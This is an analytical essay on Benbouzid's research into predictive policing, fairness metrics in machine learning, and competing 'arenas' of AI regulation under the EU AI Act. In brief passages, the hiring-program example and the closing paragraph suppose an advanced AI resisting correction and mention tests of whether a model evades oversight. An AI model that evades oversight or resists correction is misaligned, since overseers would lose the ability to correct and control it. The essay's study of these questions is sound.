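Unequal targeting can also reinforce itself through a feedback loop, in which a prediction helps produce the data that seem to confirm it. If two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but police have recorded 20 cases in one and 10 in the other, software sends more patrols to the first. Officers there then discover more cases, and the next forecast shows an even larger difference.

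The danger depends on the type of crime. Police discover most drug offences themselves, so the number they record depends heavily on where they look. Burglary victims can report a crime whether or not a patrol was nearby, and if patrols deter burglars, recorded burglaries may fall. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crimes in Oakland, California, and found that it would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys suggested similar drug use across races. This is good evidence of the risk with drug data, but not about burglary.

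For this reason, PredPol advised its customers not to predict drug crimes. Four did so anyway, including Piscataway, New Jersey, which received nearly 9,600 such predictions.

Police records show that officers in Elgin, Illinois, made 121 arrests at the Buena Vista housing complex in less than three years, many for domestic abuse or outstanding warrants. The city's deputy police chief, Adam Schuessler, told The Markup that these incidents and emergency calls fed the algorithm, which made 2,900 predictions for the complex over 29 months. But he attributed the heavy police presence there to other programmes. The case shows that past policing influenced the predictions, but not that the predictions brought more police.

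### The software's fate and the law

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020. The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes a gunshot-detection system, hired its engineers and acquired some of its technology. SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab in 2018, so the two competing approaches ended up in one company.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or an assessment of personality to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, such as PredPol's red squares.

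This leaves most of the French tools that La Quadrature du Net investigated outside the ban. The French authorities had already abandoned one, PredVol, which forecast car thefts, and paused another, PAVED, in 2019. Edicia said it had sold its Smart Police software, which includes a prediction module, to more than 350 municipal forces. La Quadrature du Net wants place-based systems banned too, arguing that they have little or no effect on crime and may intensify discrimination.

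### From privacy to fairness

FairML, the research field of fairness in machine learning, aims to change systems that make unfair predictions rather than ban them. Benbouzid (2022), in *L’équité dans la machine*, traces the field to researchers who had worked on privacy. He highlights three women. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum analysed bias in computer systems with Batya Friedman in 1996. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork helped develop differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics to protect individuals. Latanya Sweeney, also a computer scientist, created methods for anonymising data and in 2013 exposed discrimination in online advertising.

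Computer scientists who had worked on privacy were used to expressing a disputed value in mathematics while still arguing about what it meant. Benbouzid thinks this experience shaped FairML and its annual conference, FAccT, where computer scientists work with lawyers, philosophers and social scientists.

The field changed what its members meant by bias. Engineers usually define bias as a systematic departure from the "ground truth", the reality outside the model. But if a company has long refused to promote women, a program trained on its records might predict very accurately whom it will promote, and so help it continue discriminating. Better measurement would not solve this, because the unfairness lies in the reality that the program predicts. Bias then becomes a question of justice, and designers must decide whether to reproduce that reality or try to change it.

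### Why fairness metrics conflict

This choice became prominent through a dispute over COMPAS, software that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the software's errors affected racial groups unequally. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the scores were equally reliable for each group.

Both can be right. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 50% of the first group and 20% of the second reoffend. The software flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of its flags are correct in each.

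| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 75 | 30 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 15% | 3.75% |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to receive a false alarm as a similar person in group B. This follows from the reoffending rates. If p is the proportion who reoffend, r the share of reoffenders flagged and v the share of flags that are correct, then:

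false alarm rate = r × (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − v) / v)

When r and v are the same in both groups, the false alarm rate can be equal only if p is also the same or the software makes no false alarms. Raising group B's false alarm rate to 15% while still flagging 120 reoffenders would mean 120 false alarms, so only half of the group's flags would be correct. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a more general version of this conflict exists for risk scores. Designers therefore have to decide which kind of equality matters most.

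They might instead choose statistical parity, which requires the same share of each group to receive a given decision. In the example, the software flags 37.5% of group A and 15% of group B, so it fails this test too. In *État de l'art*, Pégny (2023) points out that parity in decisions does not guarantee equal representation. If 60 men and 3 women apply for building jobs and the employer accepts a third of each, it hires 20 men and one woman. Pégny concludes that a metric is a tool that may or may not suit a given context, rather than a definition of fairness.

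The disagreement over PredPol is similar. The Markup compared the people in targeted areas with the wider population, a comparison close to statistical parity. MacDonald defended predictions that followed reported crime, much as Northpointe defended scores that were equally reliable. Patrols may also protect residents from burglary while exposing them to unwanted stops, so whether a fair map would give a neighbourhood more patrols or fewer depends on which effect is greater.

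In his 2018 paper, Benbouzid discusses the "hassle rate", which the legal scholar Jane Bambauer proposed as a standard for limiting unwanted stops. It is the number of innocent people searched divided by the number of innocent people in the population, the same calculation as the false alarm rate in the table, with searches in place of flags. A legal limit on the hassle rate would protect the public even where searches often found offenders. Benbouzid objects that this would replace legal judgement with arithmetic and leave judges a marginal role. But judges could still enforce the limit, and a number would give them a definite standard.

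### Trained judgement instead of realism?

Benbouzid also describes approaches that require more interpretation from designers. A system that produces equal results for women and for ethnic minorities may still be unfair to women within a minority, so Dwork and colleagues proposed treating similar individuals similarly, which requires someone to decide what counts as similar. Other researchers ask whether a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object that race and sex are not separate attributes that one can change without changing the rest of a person's life.

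Benbouzid concludes from these disputes that FairML is abandoning metrological realism, the view that statistics measure a reality that exists independently of measurement. He sees it moving towards what Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call trained judgement, a form of objectivity that relies on an expert's justified judgement instead of trying to remove judgement. A designer cannot be neutral between incompatible metrics but can state which one the system uses and defend the choice. Benbouzid calls this "reasonable partiality".

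Benbouzid presents the approaches as a progression towards interpretation, although he acknowledges that his diagram does not follow the order in which they appeared. Dwork's proposal dates from 2012, four years before the best-known argument for equalising errors between groups. The sequence is therefore better evidence that researchers held a range of positions than that their views changed steadily over time.

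Not everyone in the debate shares the ambition to build justice into the machine. In *Introduction au dossier « Équité en apprentissage automatique »* (2022), Benbouzid quotes the statistician Gilbert Saporta's view that we cannot expect algorithms to correct inequalities.

A more serious objection is that choosing a metric politically does not make the measurement any less realist. A designer may decide for moral reasons to equalise false alarms, but a false alarm exists only if there is a fact about who reoffended. Critics who call police data biased likewise assume that the true distribution of crime differs from the recorded one. Jean-Marie John-Mathews, Dominique Cardon and Christine Balagué offer some support in *From reality to world. A critical perspective on AI fairness*, where they describe criticism of unfair machine learning as "realist" because it relies on demographic categories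 that institutions have already established. They use the word differently, for reliance on these categories rather than for the existence of what statisticians measure, but they too find that much of the field starts from an existing reality.

Benbouzid could reply that people must still decide what to count and which errors matter. That is true, and it supports the need for trained judgement without requiring us to give up realism. Allocating patrols by need would be a political decision, but a city that did so would still have to find out how many burglaries went unreported.

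## How does Benbouzid map the conflicts over AI ethics, risk and regulation?

FairML researchers are one of several groups that want to bring AI under control, and these groups disagree about what needs controlling. Benbouzid mapped the disagreement with Yannick Meneceur, a French magistrate, and Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar, in *Quatre nuances de régulation de l'intelligence artificielle* ("Four shades of AI regulation", 2022). The article, whose subtitle translates as "a cartography of conflicts of definition", argues that disputes over how to regulate AI are largely disputes over what AI is.

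### The questions behind the project

The article appeared in an issue of *Réseaux* that Benbouzid edited with Dominique Cardon. In their call for papers, *La gouvernance de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, Benbouzid and Cardon (2021) asked what kinds of regulation were emerging, and at what national or supranational level. They also asked how engineers themselves were trying to make machines fair, explainable and therefore acceptable, and what alternatives critical movements were proposing, and by what means.

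Benbouzid and Cardon thought the "wave of promises" about AI was a good subject for social scientists. The media, scientists, experts, companies and politicians were framing the social issues around vague forecasts and anticipated risks. Framing means presenting an issue as one kind of problem, which favours certain experts and remedies. For example, framing AI as a problem of biased data suggests that statisticians can repair it, while framing it as a problem of employers' power over workers gives unions and courts a stronger claim to deal with it.

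The editors required every proposal to name its fieldwork or its body of documents, which was sensible in a field with far more opinion than empirical research. According to a later call from *Réseaux*, over a hundred reports on AI ethics had appeared by 2020, but there were few empirical studies of how people produced and used them.

Proposals were due on 29 March 2021, about three weeks before the European Commission published its draft AI Act. Superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was not in any of the three questions, but it became one of the four parts of the 2022 map.

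### Four arenas

Benbouzid, Meneceur and Smuha followed the different meanings of AI through the debates and mapped the places, people and approaches involved. According to their abstract in Cairn.info's online reading list *Intelligence artificielle et sciences sociales*, they found four "normative arenas", or settings where people argue about rules for AI. In the table below, the things to be controlled follow the abstract, while the speakers and remedies are typical examples.

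| Arena | Typical speakers | Danger | What to control | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Transhumanists, some AI safety researchers | A machine more capable than people pursues the wrong goals | Its alignment with human values | Alignment research, limits on development |
| Certification | Computer scientists | Machines are unfair, opaque or unreliable | The machine's technical properties | Tests, metrics, explanations |
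| Fundamental rights | Rights groups, lawyers, critical researchers | AI harms people's rights and strengthens the powerful | The balance of power | Legal rights, public scrutiny, bans |
| European market | EU institutions, standards bodies | Companies sell unsafe products and services | Product safety | Standards, checks before sale, market surveillance |

Transhumanists hope to use technology to extend human abilities beyond their biological limits. Many have written about superintelligence as both a hope and a danger.

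The word "control" appears in all four arenas with different meanings. The French *contrôle* can mean mastery or inspection; a ticket inspector, for example, is a *contrôleur*. People who fear superintelligence want mastery over a machine that might resist them, while European market regulators mostly want inspection.

The history of the AI Act supports the authors' emphasis on definitions. The Commission's 2021 draft defined AI by a list of techniques, including machine learning, symbolic methods and ordinary statistics. The law adopted in 2024 covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and leaves out those that only apply rules written by people. A spreadsheet that gives job applicants two points for a degree and one for each year of experience could have counted as AI under the draft, but does not under the final law.

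### One hiring program, four problems

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications, 600 from men and 400 from women, and uses a program trained on its past hiring decisions to choose 100 people for interview. The program picks 80 men and 20 women.

Computer scientists concerned with certification would see a measurable fault. The program selects 13.3% of the men and 5% of the women, so a woman's chance of being selected is 0.375 times a man's. American guidelines on employment discrimination treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The developers could adjust the program until it chose 60 men and 40 women, and publish their test results.

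A union or a rights group might reply that the corrected program still lets an employer turn away 900 people without giving any of them a reason. On this view, the problem is the employer's power over applicants, and the remedy might be human review, an explanation that applicants can contest, or a ban on such programs.

Useful explanations are hard to obtain in practice. *Le principe d'explicabilité de l'IA et son application dans les organisations* (2023) draws on interviews with people who design and introduce AI in 17 organisations. These organisations largely replaced explanations with performance indicators. They used experts from the relevant industry to confirm that a program's results looked coherent, rather than to find out how it worked.

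European regulators would treat the program as a product. The AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) explain in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the provider of such a system must test it against harmonised standards, which are common European technical specifications. For hiring software, the provider normally does this testing itself. It can then affix the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods, and sell the program throughout the EU.

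The program is a small example of the problem alignment researchers study, though few people would regard it as a threat to humanity. The company wanted good employees, but the program learned to imitate past recruiters instead. Researchers fear that a far more capable system might also have the wrong goal and prevent people from correcting it. Research on that danger would do little to help the women this program rejected.

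A program could therefore pass its fairness tests and carry the CE mark while rejected applicants still had no effective way to challenge it.

### Laws that combine the arenas

The AI Act already combines at least two of the arenas. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe it as a hybrid of product safety law and fundamental rights protection, and warn that the combination can fail if it does not allow for the structural differences between these traditions. Engineers can agree on how much current a toaster may leak and write the limit into a standard, but they have no comparable way to settle how unequal the hiring program's shortlist may be, and a judge might want to know the circumstances before deciding.

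Benbouzid, Meneceur and Smuha returned to the Act in a talk listed in the January 2023 programme of EHESS (2023), a Paris graduate school of social sciences. The talk's title calls the market the "base dogmatique" of AI control. The phrase suggests that they saw the market as the foundation of the law, with other concerns built on top. It need not be an accusation of dogmatism, because *dogmatique* refers to doctrine in French legal writing.

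Much of the Act fits that description. Even products that its high-risk requirements don't apply to are still covered by general product safety law, which applies "as a safety net", according to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The map fits less well with the rules on general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, which can perform many different tasks. Negotiators agreed these rules in December 2023, more than a year after the map appeared. A hiring program falls under strict rules because of its use, whereas a general-purpose model does so because of its capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against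 attackers.

One recital of the Act lists many risks that developers should consider, including harmful bias, discrimination and difficulty controlling models that do not follow human intentions. The Act therefore uses technical tests and market regulation to address concerns from both the superintelligence and the rights arenas.

Lawmakers could combine the arenas further. A single law could place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers pay for harm their models cause to other people, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

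Individuals also cross the boundaries between arenas. The concerns of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, fall in at least two. He is a prominent voice on catastrophic risk, and in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he recalls having also discussed discrimination and the concentration of expertise, power and capital in a few hands.

The four arenas are thus better understood as ways of defining a problem than as camps with separate members. They still help explain lawmakers' choices. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, which makes sense if the danger is an unsafe product. Someone who fears losing control of a model would want to inspect it while it is still in the laboratory, as evaluators could under the imagined law.

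None of the map's four arenas is centred on rivalry between states, an important motive for regulating AI or for declining to. Ifri (2024), a French institute for international relations, describes several narratives that influence the development of AI and its early regulation. They include the race for power and the fear of falling behind, as well as human extinction and the "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence runs beyond human control. The map also has no place for people who want less control because they think regulation holds back innovation. Leaving them out is understandable in a study of how people want to control AI, but lawmakers have to bargain with them.

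### How AI became a public problem

Other researchers have found similar divisions using different evidence. In *Robots vs algorithmes*, published in the same issue of *Réseaux*, Crépel and Cardon (2022) used automated text analysis to study a large collection of English-language press articles. They found two main kinds of criticism, one about injustices produced by algorithms and the other about the autonomy of AI and robots. The two kinds involved different machines, people, issues and time frames.

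Crépel and Cardon date the major waves of promises and warnings about AI to the early 1960s, the 1990s and the mid-2010s. Their result supports the map's separation of fundamental rights from superintelligence. But newspapers may separate the two subjects more sharply than people do, since the same researcher can give one interview about bias and another about extinction.

Specialists can be more isolated from each other than the AI Act suggests. *La prédiction du risque en justice pénale aux États-Unis* (2023) follows the dispute over COMPAS, software that estimates the risk of reoffending, among data scientists and people in criminal justice. Data scientists concentrated on the conflict between fairness criteria and on whether machines predict better than people, and paid little attention to how courts used the software. People in criminal justice wanted to know what judges did with the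 scores, and the affair led lawmakers and prisoners' rights groups to change their views. This is good evidence that certification and rights can remain separate discussions even when both begin with the same software.

In *L'intelligence artificielle dans l'espace public*, Bellon and Velkovska (2023) explain how AI reached the public agenda. They combined French press articles from 2000 to 2019 with public reports from 2006 to 2019 and interviews with scientists, journalists and members of institutions. They traced how claims changed as these moved between the media, science and politics. Bellon and Velkovska are more interested in how AI became something to control than in what people want to control, which Benbouzid and his co-authors classify.

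In the abstract on Cairn.info, Bellon and Velkovska answer that technological, economic, media and political factors converged. AI ethics became a matter for regulation without much involvement from what the philosopher John Dewey called a "concerned public", people who investigate a problem together and mobilise around it. They see the rise of ethical debate mainly as a sign that private interests were gaining influence over the field. Their view is less hopeful than Benbouzid and Cardon's call for papers, which devoted a separate question to protest movements.

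Their evidence ends before chatbots gave millions of people direct experience of AI, so the public's absence may have been specific to that period. They also deny that a real scientific revolution lay behind the wave. That may be how French researchers saw things in 2019, but the claim would be hard to defend for AI in 2026.

### Framing and truth

AI safety researchers could object that classifying a concern as a discourse does not settle whether it is true. The map's wording strengthens this objection, because controversy analysis is supposed to treat all sides alike. Benbouzid, Meneceur and Smuha call the debate on superintelligence "transhumanist speculations", while they call certification a "science" and speak of AI's "harmful effects" on fundamental rights. Only the last two descriptions give any credit to the people described.

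The authors also had their own positions in the debate. Smuha had coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose ethics guidelines influenced the Act, and Meneceur had worked on AI policy at the Council of Europe. Their experience gave them close knowledge of European regulation, but it may also have made that arena look more solid than the others.

The label "transhumanist" is too narrow for the current concern about superintelligence. Many safety researchers fear superintelligence without wanting to transcend human biology. Bengio said he examined the arguments about catastrophe because he wanted "to be convinced that we need not worry".

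Some critics go much further than Benbouzid and his co-authors. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, examines two widely discussed warnings about superintelligence and calls the existential-risk thesis an "ideological distraction". Talk of extinction may well distract from present harms, but that would not make extinction unlikely. El Louadi's evidence also stops in 2025, and AI has advanced considerably since then.

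A sociologist could answer that even a real danger has to be framed. Even if superintelligence were proven to threaten humanity, people would still face political choices. They would have to decide whether the companies building it, a national regulator or an international body should judge when a model is safe, and whose values count when a machine is called "aligned".

The reply justifies studying the superintelligence debate alongside the others, but a government could not use it to decide how to divide a limited budget between preventing discrimination and preventing catastrophe. To decide that, the government needs some estimate of how likely and how serious each danger is.

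Benbouzid's work on PredPol suggests one way to go beyond describing the positions. There he also asked a seismologist to try PredPol's method on real data. Researchers can likewise give an AI model a chance to evade oversight and observe what it does. A single test could not confirm or refute a forecast about superintelligence. But if both sides said beforehand which results would change their minds, they would have to state their assumptions, which is what Benbouzid wanted from his "critical tests".
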